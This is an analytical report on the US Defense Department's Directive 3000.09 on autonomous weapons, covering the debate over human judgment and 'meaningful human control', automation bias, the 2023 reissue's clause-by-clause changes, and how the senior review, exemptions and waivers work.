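The belief that the directive requires a human in the loop persists. After President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). This is incorrect in the usual sense of the phrase, because the directive allows weapons that pick their own targets.

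A more charitable interpretation is that the official meant someone always authorizes the mission. Bob Work used the phrase this way when speaking to Scharre for *Army of None*. He imagined a missile fired from 150 nautical miles away into an area where sensors had located a Russian battalion. The missile would select tanks, artillery or infantry vehicles to hit on its own. Work still thought there would always be "a man or woman in the loop", since a person would have launched it and specified the types of target. But if launching a weapon puts someone in the loop, the phrase no longer distinguishes a weapon whose operator picks out one tank from a weapon that searches for tanks on its own. Horowitz suggests dropping the "loop" language because it falsely implies continuous human oversight.

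The confusion has practical effects. In February 2019 the Army asked industry for ideas for ATLAS, a targeting system that would help ground vehicles "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than the current manual process. Eleven days later, C4ISRNET reported, the request had a new paragraph stating that ATLAS would comply with the directive. This would have falsely reassured anyone who thought the directive required human approval of each shot. Horowitz worries about the opposite effect, that officers will avoid developing useful weapons because they wrongly believe the directive prohibits them.

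### The case for "meaningful human control"

Many of the directive's critics would prefer a requirement for "meaningful human control", a phrase that the British campaign group Article 36 put forward in 2013. Human Rights Watch objected the same year that nobody could tell what an "appropriate level" of judgment was. Could one operator managing a dozen supervised autonomous weapons meet the standard? Human Rights Watch accepted that a concrete definition was difficult at that stage but thought the Pentagon would need one if it pursued greater autonomy. Ten years later, Human Rights Watch found that the 2023 text still did not make clear what the appropriate level was or who would determine it.

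Human Rights Watch argues that "control" is broader than "judgment" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. An operator who realizes that a missile is heading for an ambulance has exercised judgment, but protecting the patients also requires the ability to stop the missile. Human Rights Watch (2018) called "meaningful human control" the strongest of the wordings that governments had proposed, and said the word "meaningful" was there to ensure that control "should not be illusory".

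The United States replied in its 2018 paper that people interpret "human control" in too many ways for it to help the discussion, and that control is only a means of using force lawfully and as intended. Scharre and Horowitz have objected more specifically that strict versions of the standard would condemn weapons that hardly anyone opposes. In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre took as his example the minimum standards proposed by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group that campaigns on the issue. These would require a commander to have full awareness of the target area, the ability to react to any change in it, time to deliberate on the target and on likely accidental effects, and a means of rapidly calling off the attack. Scharre wrote in 2014 that, strictly interpreted, this would ban "virtually every weapon since the invention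 of the catapult". Catapult crews can't call back a stone after launching it, for example, and artillery crews often can't see where their shells will land.

In 2015 Horowitz and Scharre tried to give the phrase a meaning that existing weapons could meet. Just Security's *Defining “Meaningful Human Control” Over Autonomous Weapons* sets out three components:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
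- They have enough information to ensure that the attack is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Designers and testers have done their work, and operators have had the training, to keep the weapon under effective control.

Horowitz and Scharre count a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy plane beyond visual range as having meaningful control, even though the pilot knows about the target only through sensors and computers and has perhaps a few seconds to decide.

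Their objection to a single strict standard is persuasive. No one level of supervision would suit both a gun that has seconds to stop a missile and a tank driving through a town. But the Pentagon could set different levels for different kinds of weapon, as the 2012 directive did for armed drones that lose contact with their operators. It could also publish examples of designs that would fail. The need for flexibility explains why the directive sets no universal number of operators or seconds, but not why outsiders can't find out what the Pentagon considers appropriate for a particular type of weapon. The Senate's 2026 defense bill uses the same phrase and, as NOTUS noted, doesn't define it either.

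Horowitz and Scharre pointed out that "meaningful" is no more precise than "appropriate". The disagreement is over whether there should be a minimum level of human control. Human Rights Watch wants governments to prohibit any weapon that falls below such a minimum, and also to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The directive lets officials approve a weapon with very little human involvement in individual attacks if they think that level suits the weapon and its use.

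The Geneva talks, which began as informal meetings in 2014 and became a formal group of government experts in 2017, have not resolved this. The group works by consensus, so a few governments can block an agreement. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that international forums still had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. About 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations had called for a preemptive ban, which the United States did not support.

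### How people follow automated advice

A person who has the chance to exercise judgment may not take it, like the operator in the 2018 paper who presses the button by reflex. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to trust their system, but automation bias isn't limited to badly trained soldiers.

Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, some respondents received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as highly competent to some of them and as less competent to others.

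People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which leveled off among people who knew the most. People's answers also depended on how hard the task was, how much they trusted AI in general and how the adviser was described.

The participants were members of the public answering a survey with no lives at stake, so the experiment can't show how often a missile crew would accept a false classification. But if the pattern holds for soldiers, a short course on an AI-enabled weapon could be worse than none, because it might replace a beginner's caution with misplaced confidence. That would fit Hawley's complaint that the Army moved people out of Patriot crews before they became proficient.

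### What an operator can catch

Even an operator with no automation bias can judge only the information available. In the example of the drone in the valley, the army might now require a person to approve every attack. Over a month, the drone might find 20 vehicles with the right radar signature: 19 rocket launchers and the well-drilling truck. The operator's screen would show each of them as the same red symbol. The operator could approve all 20 attacks and kill the driver, or reject all 20 and make the drone useless. Rejecting one at random would spare the driver one time in 20.

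This operator is in the loop and has full control over each shot, but the screen shows only the faulty rule's conclusion. Launchers hidden under netting don't appear on it, so the operator can't correct that error either. The directive's requirement for feedback on "system status" wouldn't help, because the system is working normally. A camera image of the truck might help, since it would give the operator evidence independent of the radar signature.

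Stanislav Petrov had such evidence. He was the Soviet officer on duty in September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported, with its highest level of confidence, that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. *Army of None* recounts that he found it odd for a surprise attack to consist of only five missiles. He called the operators of ground-based radars, who saw nothing, and he reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the alarm. The lieutenant who approved the shot at the Tornado also sought a second opinion, but the answers she got were inconclusive.

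People can also recognize when a rule is wrong for a particular case. In 2004 Scharre was in an Army sniper team on the Afghan border when a girl of five or six circled the team's position with two goats, reporting its location to Taliban fighters by radio. Acting as a spotter made her a lawful target, but the soldiers saw a child, and none of them considered shooting her. Scharre writes that a machine programmed to kill lawful enemy combatants would have attacked.

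The operator of an autonomous weapon that searches for its own targets does not have that view. In a 2018 talk about *Army of None*, Scharre gave the example of the Israeli Harpy, a drone that can circle for up to two and a half hours looking for enemy radars. Whoever launches it only has to think that there are probably radars in the area. "The human doesn't need to know the particulars of that situation," Scharre said. People therefore have to exercise judgment in advance, about the target description and the choice of area.

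It can work quite well there if the description is good. Few civilian objects emit the signals of a military radar, and a commander can keep the Harpy away from places where one might. Work reassured Scharre that robots "will only hit the targets that you program in". That is a good answer to the fear that a machine will run amok, but it doesn't address the danger to the well driller, whose truck matched the target that the engineers had programmed in.

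The 2012 directive's rule on training is probably the one that could best have protected him. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, officials must make sure that commanders and operators have the training and doctrine to understand the "capabilities, and limitations of the system's autonomy in realistic operational conditions". If someone had discovered that a folded drilling mast looks like a launcher on radar, that knowledge would have belonged in the training. Before releasing the drone, the commander could then have asked who was digging wells in the valley.

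## The 2023 reissue, clause by clause

The 2023 text keeps the 2012 rule on training and the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but many of the clauses around them are different. The 2012 directive was due to expire on November 21, 2022 unless officials renewed it, and the Department of Defense has to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Horowitz told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release, according to Breaking Defense.

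Officials played down the changes. Horowitz called the reissue "not a major policy change" in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future role*. Garamone reported that the department's leaders still thought the 2012 directive was fundamentally sound but wanted to update it for new technology, a changed security environment and the department's reorganization.

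The central sentence on human judgment differs from the 2012 version by one word, "will" in place of "shall". Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, an annotated copy of the new directive, wrote that changing this language would have been "very significant", because US diplomats rely on the phrase at the United Nations. But the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, and some of the new material changes what the military services have to do. The main differences are as follows:

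| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, geographic area and other relevant constraints |
| Risks to non-targets | No separate check | Senior officials check the design and planned use before development |
| Reprogramming | No requirement | Tests must show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| After fielding | New tests if the weapon changes | Also monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
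| Modified weapons | No rule on when a change needs a new review | New review if the changes go substantially beyond the earlier approval |
| AI ethical principles | None | Five principles apply to any AI in the weapon |
| Help with the senior review | None | Working group and flowchart |
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases and platforms, on site or on board | Adds networked defense and the defense of uncrewed vehicles |
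| Targets of those defensive weapons | Anything except humans | "Materiel targets" |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No such rule |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | To "provide sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Usual verb for a duty | "Shall", sometimes "will" | "Will" |
| Waiver | Three officials named together; legal review excepted | Any one of four officials; no exception for the legal review |

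### New limits and checks

The 2023 text keeps the 2012 directive's time limit on engagements and adds a geographic limit and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". A drone that a commander sends to hunt in one valley for two hours now has to stop or ask for further input before pursuing a target into the next valley, even if an hour remains.

Scharre concluded that the department cannot field autonomous weapons unbounded in time and geography, and Human Rights Watch also welcomed the change. But the directive sets no maximum time or area. The limits depend on the commander's intentions, so this clause would not stop a commander who intended to search an entire sea.

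The check on risks to non-targets applies only to weapons that need senior review. Before formal development, the three officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use together account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". The Department of Defense gives the weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" as an example of what to examine. Scharre considered this addition important because much of the concern about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target. The list of checks before fielding has no matching item, so officials don't have to repeat the check once testers have seen how the weapon behaves.

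The 2023 text also adds a suggestion that the operator's display clearly show what the operator has to do and what the weapon will do by itself. This could have helped in the F/A-18 shootdown, when the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready and the batteries, still in automatic mode, fired by themselves.

Two further additions address problems that appear after a weapon enters service. Before fielding a weapon that needs senior review, officials must verify that testers have shown it can be reprogrammed fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors". For any weapon with AI, whether or not it needs that review, testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its autonomy algorithms on new data. If a drone attacked a well-drilling truck, the army using it would have a chance to correct the radar signature before its drones encountered another such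 truck.

The other addition is monitoring. The 2012 directive required new tests when a weapon changed, but a weapon can also become dangerous when only its environment changes. Patriot's criteria for recognizing missiles stayed the same while many friendly aircraft entered the airspace over Iraq. Under the 2023 text, the services must watch for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing. Weapons that need senior review must also have a "monitoring regime" before fielding, to detect changes in environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures.

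The reissue also requires the senior officials to review a modified weapon again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Scharre called this requirement "particularly consequential". Human Rights Watch thought it might address an old complaint that the first armed drones escaped proper review because the military had originally deployed them unarmed, for surveillance. The directive gives no threshold, so someone still has to decide which differences are substantial.

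### The AI ethical principles

The department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the 2023 text makes them part of the directive:

- Responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI.
- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant personnel understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and design.
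- Reliable: each AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and testing covers those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the department designs AI to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior.

According to Scharre, it was unclear before the reissue how the department's AI ethical principles related to the directive. Horowitz explained that AI in an autonomous weapon now has to follow the same guidelines as any other AI in the department. A weapon that picks its targets with a simple handwritten rule and no AI can fall outside the principles.

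For every weapon under the directive, with or without AI, designers must also use technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can understand, audit and explain, to a degree that suits the possible consequences of an unintended engagement. Scharre linked this requirement to the rise of deep learning since 2012. Deep learning systems learn their behavior from data, and even their developers often struggle to explain a particular result.

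As written, the principles are too general to test a weapon against. The directive assigns two officials, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements". It also requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's 2022 Responsible AI strategy. But in January 2026, Defense One (2026) reported that the department, in its new AI strategy, counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the "blockers" it wanted to eliminate.

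### A working group and a flowchart

The 2012 directive required a senior review for some weapons but didn't explain how to get one. Scharre told Breaking Defense that people in the military services didn't necessarily know whom to talk to or how to start. Under the 2023 text, they must send requests to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, Horowitz's office at the time. A one-page flowchart shows the yes-or-no questions that determine whether a weapon needs the review.

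The new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises the services on the same question and helps them identify problems with a weapon before senior officials see it. Its members represent the department's policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices, along with four parts of the Joint Staff. Horowitz described its job as gathering information for the senior officials, "to essentially put the paper package together". The group doesn't approve weapons, so the department's chief weapons tester has a representative on the group but no vote on approval.

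The reissue also closes a gap in the ordinary process for buying weapons. Scharre wrote that nothing in that process had previously made anyone ask whether a weapon needed senior review. Under the 2023 text, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must require a written record whenever a program decides that its weapon is exempt from that review. Programs should make this record before formal development and again before fielding.

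### Wider exemptions for defensive weapons

In 2012 the Department of Defense exempted some operator-supervised autonomous weapons from senior review. The exemption covered weapons stationed at a crewed base, or aboard a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft, to defend it against attacks that were "time-critical" or came in overwhelming numbers. The 2023 text extends the exemption to "networked defense", in which the weapon can be away from the place it protects. Scharre pointed out that the old rule had kept people close enough to shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand.

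The clause doesn't specify what such a weapon should do if its network link fails. Breaking Defense concluded that the weapon may still fire in that case, even with nobody on site to supervise it. But the exemption covers only weapons designed to let an operator stop an engagement before damage becomes unacceptable, and a remote operator cannot do that without a working link. An engineer could reasonably read the clause as either allowing or forbidding the weapon to fire.

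A second new exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. Scharre noticed that this one isn't limited to time-critical or overwhelming attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon for self-defense. If the dog came near enemy tanks, it could fight them, and nobody would have needed senior approval to build it.

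The example is far-fetched, since an operator would have to be supervising the dog and the commander would have to call the fight defensive. But the reissue lacks the condition that would clearly have ruled it out. The 2012 exemption protected people who might die if their defenses reacted too slowly, so the reason for skipping the review is also weaker when a vehicle has no one aboard.

The defensive exemptions now cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment. The 2012 version allowed any targets "with the exception of selecting humans", which Scharre considers equivalent. Breaking Defense pointed out that enemy tanks usually have people inside, but that was equally true of enemy aircraft and vehicles under the 2012 wording. In both versions, this limit is only a condition for skipping the senior review. Neither prohibits autonomous weapons that target people, and senior officials can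 approve them.

### The missing rule on lost communications

The 2023 text drops the 2012 rule that kept semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms from picking new targets after losing contact with their operators. Scharre, who annotated only the changes he thought most significant, did not comment on the deletion.

Other clauses preserve part of the protection. A semi-autonomous weapon now avoids senior review only if it has no mode intended to make it function as an autonomous weapon. A drone built to choose its own targets whenever an enemy jammed its radio would have such a mode, so senior officials would have to approve it. A weapon must still stop or ask for input if it can't complete an engagement as its commander intended.

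These clauses do not fully replace the old rule, which required designers to prevent a particular behavior, because the new condition depends on what designers intended. If a software error made a drone start picking targets when its signal dropped, the drone would still count as semi-autonomous because nobody intended it to do so, and it could reach the field without senior review. Its makers would have to rely on the general rules on testing and minimizing failures to catch the problem.

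### "Sufficient confidence" and "will"

The 2012 directive required testing, training and doctrine to "ensure" that weapons would function as anticipated, stay within their limits and be robust enough to minimize failures. The 2023 reissue requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons will do so. Scharre called this a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch made the same criticism. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, noted that the phrase appears six times in the new text and nowhere in the original.

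That count overstates the change. Four of the six uses are in new clauses on monitoring, so they don't weaken any 2012 wording. Only one directly replaces "ensure", and the stated purpose of the testing section is still "to ensure" that weapons function as anticipated. The new phrase is also more realistic, because no test program can guarantee how a weapon will behave in combat. But the directive doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient.

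The change from "shall" to "will" is less significant. The department said it had followed its style guide, and Human Rights Watch itself cites the relevant instruction: "Do not use 'shall.'" The 2012 text already used "will" for one of its most important duties, that systems "will go through" rigorous verification, validation and testing. The 2023 text keeps "must" for the senior approvals, and in one place it is firmer. Legal reviews now "must address" whether a weapon is consistent with the law, whereas under the 2012 text they "should" ensure that it is.

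### Changes to the definitions

The 2012 text defined an unintended engagement as force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not intend to target. The 2023 text replaces "resulting in damage to" with "against" and refers to the intentions of commanders as well as operators. Human Rights Watch worried that the new wording would leave out indirect harm, such as civilian suffering caused by damage to civilian infrastructure. A Pentagon official replied that the department had meant to broaden the term to include anything the weapon targeted that it wasn't designed to target.

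The new definition of "unintended engagement" now covers a missile fired at a bus by mistake, even if it misses. But it no longer covers harm to people or objects that nobody attacked, unless the harm is unacceptable collateral damage, which both versions include.

Human Rights Watch also objected that the department had deleted several references to "control". The 2012 text referred to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the 2023 text refers to such parties "interfering with the operation of the system". The official said the change was for technical accuracy, and that people had been asking how control differed from judgment. This deletion probably matters little, because the old phrase was about outsiders taking over a weapon, and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still requires "operator control" over the choice of targets.

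Scharre thought the most significant clarification was the new definition of a "specific target group", which excludes general classes and types of target. The definition helps to separate semi-autonomous weapons from autonomous ones. But in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) still saw a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and called for an update.

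The glossary now also defines "formal development" and "fielding", the two stages that require a senior review beforehand. Formal development starts only after a program finishes its early technology work. Horowitz told reporters that the directive does not cover the science and technology phase, which includes laboratory work and field experiments. Fielding means making a weapon available for operational use, however the department acquired it, so a prototype counts as fielded once troops can use it in operations.

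### The waiver and the legal review

The 2012 directive let the officials who conducted the senior review ask the Deputy Secretary to waive the review's requirements in an emergency, "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review". The 2023 text omits that exception, and its waiver covers the whole section on the senior review, including the steps in which officials verify that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. It also changes "and" to "or" in the list of officials who can request the waiver, which Scharre took to mean that they no longer all need to agree.

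The legal review itself remains mandatory even with a waiver, because a separate clause of the 2023 text requires the services to ensure that lawyers review any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they intend to buy or modify. The Department of Defense's general directive on buying weapons, *The Defense Acquisition System* (2020), also states that an authorized attorney "must conduct the legal review". Both that directive and the law-of-war directive that Directive 3000.09 cites for legal reviews were still on the Department of War's official list, *DoW Issuances*, in August 2026.

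A waiver can remove the senior officials' confirmation that the lawyers have finished their review. It could also affect the timing, because the senior review requires a preliminary legal review before formal development and a completed one before fielding, a schedule that the other two clauses don't repeat. The Department of Defense told the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which studies arms and conflict, that department policy requires legal reviews of weapons but sets no particular formal procedure for them.

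### A clearer path to approval

Several outside experts thought the reissue would make autonomous weapons easier to approve. Klare, a senior visiting fellow at the Arms Control Association, accepted that the ethical principles made the requirements stricter in one sense. But he saw the new text as a road map that let weapon designers proceed with confidence if they checked off each requirement. He told Breaking Defense that it was meant to "give a green light to commanders and project managers".

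A clear procedure could lead to more approvals, because officers who had avoided autonomous weapons out of confusion would now know how to propose one. It doesn't in itself lower the standard a weapon has to meet. The loosening is mostly in the exemptions, which let some weapons skip the senior review. Horowitz's description of the reissue as "not a major policy change" therefore fits the rules for weapons under review better than the rules on which weapons need review.

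Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Breaking Defense that the directive was "not a policy of self-restraint" and did nothing to stop autonomous weapons from spreading. Human Rights Watch said that more than 70 countries by then wanted a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions. It criticized the directive's new statement that minimizing failure doesn't mean "never engaging targets", arguing that weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control should never engage targets. It also asked the department to make its senior reviews transparent. Neither version of the directive requires officials to publish their decisions.

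## The senior review: which weapons go through it

An autonomous weapon needs senior review unless its intended use fits one of the directive's exemptions. This review is in addition to the checks that all weapons go through. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes it from two of them. In the legal review, which the department has conducted as a matter of policy since 1974, lawyers ask whether forces could use the weapon lawfully. Test and evaluation establishes what the weapon can do and where its limits are. In the senior review, officials decide whether the weapon satisfies the department's own policy, so they can reject a weapon that is lawful and works well.

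### Who approves a weapon and what they check

Before formal development, a weapon needs the approval of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees weapons purchases, replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Any one of the three officials can stop a weapon at either stage by withholding approval, and the directive sets no deadline for their decisions.

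The officials must verify these points:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its interface, doctrine and training allow it |
| Limits on time, area and conditions | The weapon will stop or ask for input if it can't keep to them | No matching check |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and planned use account for them | No matching check |
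| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, with monitoring for later changes |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
| Training and controls | No separate check | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
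| AI, if the weapon has any | Plans exist to follow the ethical principles | The weapon's use will follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before development, the officials mostly judge a design and a set of plans. That is a good time to question a target description, because it is still easy to change, but it is also when they know least about what the weapon will attack. For the imagined drone in the valley, they would have a radar signature and a proposal for where to use it. Someone might ask which civilian vehicles reflect radar in the same way. If nobody did, and testers found the drilling truck two years later, the officials would see that result in the test reports before fielding and could refuse approval because of it, even without a matching check on non-targets at that stage.

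The Department of Defense requires both rounds of approval for a weapon it develops and then fields. A weapon it buys ready-made would presumably need approval only before fielding. If so, a finished drone from a foreign manufacturer could enter service without the specific check on non-targets.

### When a modified weapon needs a new review

An approval covers later versions of a weapon until they differ substantially from what the officials approved. If they approved a drone for destroying air defense radars in open desert, for example, a faster engine probably wouldn't require a new review. Using the drone against the same radars among apartment blocks probably would, because the operating environment would be different. Adding trucks to its list of targets probably would too. If a new review is required, the modified drone would need approval before development and again before fielding.

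Software updates are harder to judge. Wood and Hamilton point out that forces have good reason to retrain a machine-learning model on current battlefield data, and that small changes to the data or the training can alter its behavior in ways that are hard to trace. The officials might have to review the same weapon every few weeks if every retraining counted as a substantial change, but if none did, the fielded software could end up behaving very differently from the software they approved.

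An existing weapon that has never had a senior review also needs one when engineers make it autonomous, unless its intended use is exempt. The same rule applies to upgrades of older autonomous weapons.

### How the waiver works

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define that term, limit how long a waiver can last, or require a senior review once the need has passed.

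A weapon with a waiver must still go through testing, but it skips the explicit check on risks to non-targets, which is only in the senior review. Testers would then be the people most likely to discover a bad target description, if they happened to test the weapon against the right objects.

### Four weapons on the flowchart

The directive's flowchart has four questions. A program that can answer yes to any of them follows the ordinary rules for buying weapons:

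- Does an earlier approval cover the weapon, or will forces use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends crewed bases, vehicles, ships or aircraft by engaging equipment in a time-critical or overwhelming attack?
- Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels by engaging equipment?
- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment?

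If every answer is no, the weapon goes to the senior officials. If they refuse approval, the chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

A ship's close-in defense gun, such as the Navy's Phalanx, is exempt from the senior review. It is operator-supervised, because a sailor can order it to stop. It defends a crewed ship, its targets are equipment, and a missile a few seconds away is clearly a time-critical attack. Few people object to this exemption. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a law that would give a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Even that proposal excludes time-critical defensive systems.

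A Patriot battery is a less clear case, but it would probably be exempt as a defense of crewed installations. Its semi-automatic mode doesn't exempt it, because a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous for the review. In automatic mode, however, Patriot is operator-supervised, and it usually protects bases and the people on them from missiles that arrive within minutes.

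The exemption might not apply in every case. A battery traveling with an advancing army is not providing "static defense", although the part of the exemption for crewed vehicles might cover it instead. A distant, slow aircraft might not be a time-critical threat.

Patriot would still be exempt from senior review even though its crews killed three airmen in 2003. The exemption is limited to weapons with "materiel targets", and an aircraft is materiel even with a pilot inside. It also depends on what the Army intends the battery to shoot at, and nobody intended Patriot to shoot at a returning Tornado. The flowchart has no question about what else might be in the sky. Officials consider that under "risks to non-targets", but only for weapons that need senior review. Patriot would therefore miss the check that most directly invites someone to ask whether its criteria for recognizing a missile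 are too broad.

The exemptions might matter more for future air defenses than for existing ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation describes weapons such as Patriot and Aegis as following fixed rules that engineers can trace after an accident, whereas a machine-learning system acquires its rules in training and can behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions. The exemptions depend on how forces will use a weapon, not on what kind of software it runs. If the Army replaced Patriot's classification software with a trained model and kept using the battery in the same way, the battery would probably still be exempt from senior review, though the ordinary testing rules would apply.

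A homing missile fired at a chosen group of ships is exempt from the senior review because it counts as semi-autonomous. The directive gives "a particular flotilla of enemy vessels" as an example of a specific target group. An officer who chooses the flotilla has selected the targets, even if the seeker determines which ship the missile hits.

A loitering munition sent to find any radar of a given type needs senior review. An operator chose the type, but a type is not a specific target group, so the munition selects its own targets. Letting an operator call it off would make it operator-supervised but wouldn't exempt it, because it isn't defending anything. If it only jammed the radars, it would be exempt as a non-lethal, non-kinetic weapon. With the same airframe, seeker and warhead, the munition also wouldn't need review if forces used it only against particular radars that an operator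 had already located and selected.

### Why the same weapon can belong to two classes

A homing missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous only because crews use tactics to keep other objects out of the seeker's view, which is harder for some shots than others.

Suppose a missile flies at 500 knots toward a flotilla 100 nautical miles away. The flight takes 12 minutes, and ships moving at 30 knots can travel six nautical miles in that time. If the missile gets no updates on the way, the flotilla could be anywhere in a circle of about 113 square nautical miles. From 200 nautical miles away, the flight takes 24 minutes and the circle is four times as large. The seeker might first find a ferry or fishing boat inside the circle. The crew can reduce the risk by firing from closer, using a more recent position for the flotilla, or choosing a path that avoids shipping lanes.

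All of these precautions are outside the missile. The directive doesn't specify how well they have to work, so a missile can still count as semi-autonomous even if a rushed crew fires it at a group of ships last seen an hour earlier.

Tan describes a similar problem on land. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. May the drones now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation? To do that, they would have to tell those tanks from any others nearby, although the commander selected only the formation, which has since broken up. The directive does not settle whether the drones are still semi-autonomous at that point.

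Tan writes that some weapons can operate fully autonomously but are fielded as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". His main example is the Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril. It can recognize and track targets and coordinate attacks with other drones, and Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", who supervises and can intervene. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to attack once the drone has identified a possible target, which would make it semi-autonomous in practice.

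Tan attributes the Altius's restriction to the drone's design as well as to operating procedure, so the example doesn't quite prove Tan's point. If the software blocks an attack until the operator agrees, the drone's class depends on more than doctrine. Outsiders have little evidence besides the company's descriptions. The same difficulty arose with the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that Libyan government forces used against retreating fighters. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that it had operated autonomously. The manufacturer disputes this and says a human operator is meant to carry out its strikes.

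The directive's wording may allow a weapon with an unused autonomous setting to skip senior review. The main text exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. The flowchart is looser, because its exemption depends only on whether forces intend to use the weapon as semi-autonomous. For example, a manufacturer might build a drone with a setting intended to let it choose its own targets, and a military service might order its operators never to use that setting. Under the flowchart, the service could reasonably argue that the drone needs no senior review, because the service doesn't intend to use it autonomously.

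A good argument for classifying weapons by intended use is that a test based on capability would cover many homing missiles that militaries have used for decades, along with any drone that a software update could make autonomous. Senior officials would then spend much of their time reviewing weapons that nobody planned to use autonomously.

The drawback is that the military can change how it intends to use a weapon faster than it can change the weapon itself. An enemy might start jamming the link through which operators approve each attack, and a commander might then want to turn on the dormant setting. The directive forbids this without approval, since commanders must ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon so that it no longer qualifies for an exemption. But the request would come during a war, when a waiver is easiest to justify. If the Deputy Secretary granted one, the drone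 could start choosing targets without officials having checked the risks to non-targets.

### What the public knows about the reviews

In March 2019 the Congressional Research Service reported that no weapon had gone through the senior review, explaining that the United States was not developing lethal autonomous weapons. The same year, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had "been required to undergo" it. Breaking Defense wrote that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or that the Deputy Secretary had waived the review for any that did.

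A lack of eligible proposals seems more likely, given how many officers wrongly believed that the directive banned autonomous weapons or required a human to approve each shot. The services may also have designed weapons to fit the exemptions. Three years later, Horowitz confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* (2022) that still no part of the department had triggered the complete review.

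Officials became less forthcoming after the 2023 text took effect. Five days later, according to Human Rights Watch, an official told civil society groups at a briefing that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems". DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that Horowitz and a Pentagon spokesperson gave similar replies to a reporter who asked repeatedly that year. The spokesperson also declined to say whether any weapon had gone through the review.

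At a conference in August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy and AI told DefenseScoop that the department had started the process, but suggested that the details were classified. The remark could mean that at least one weapon was under review by then, or only that the department had begun to implement the new procedure.

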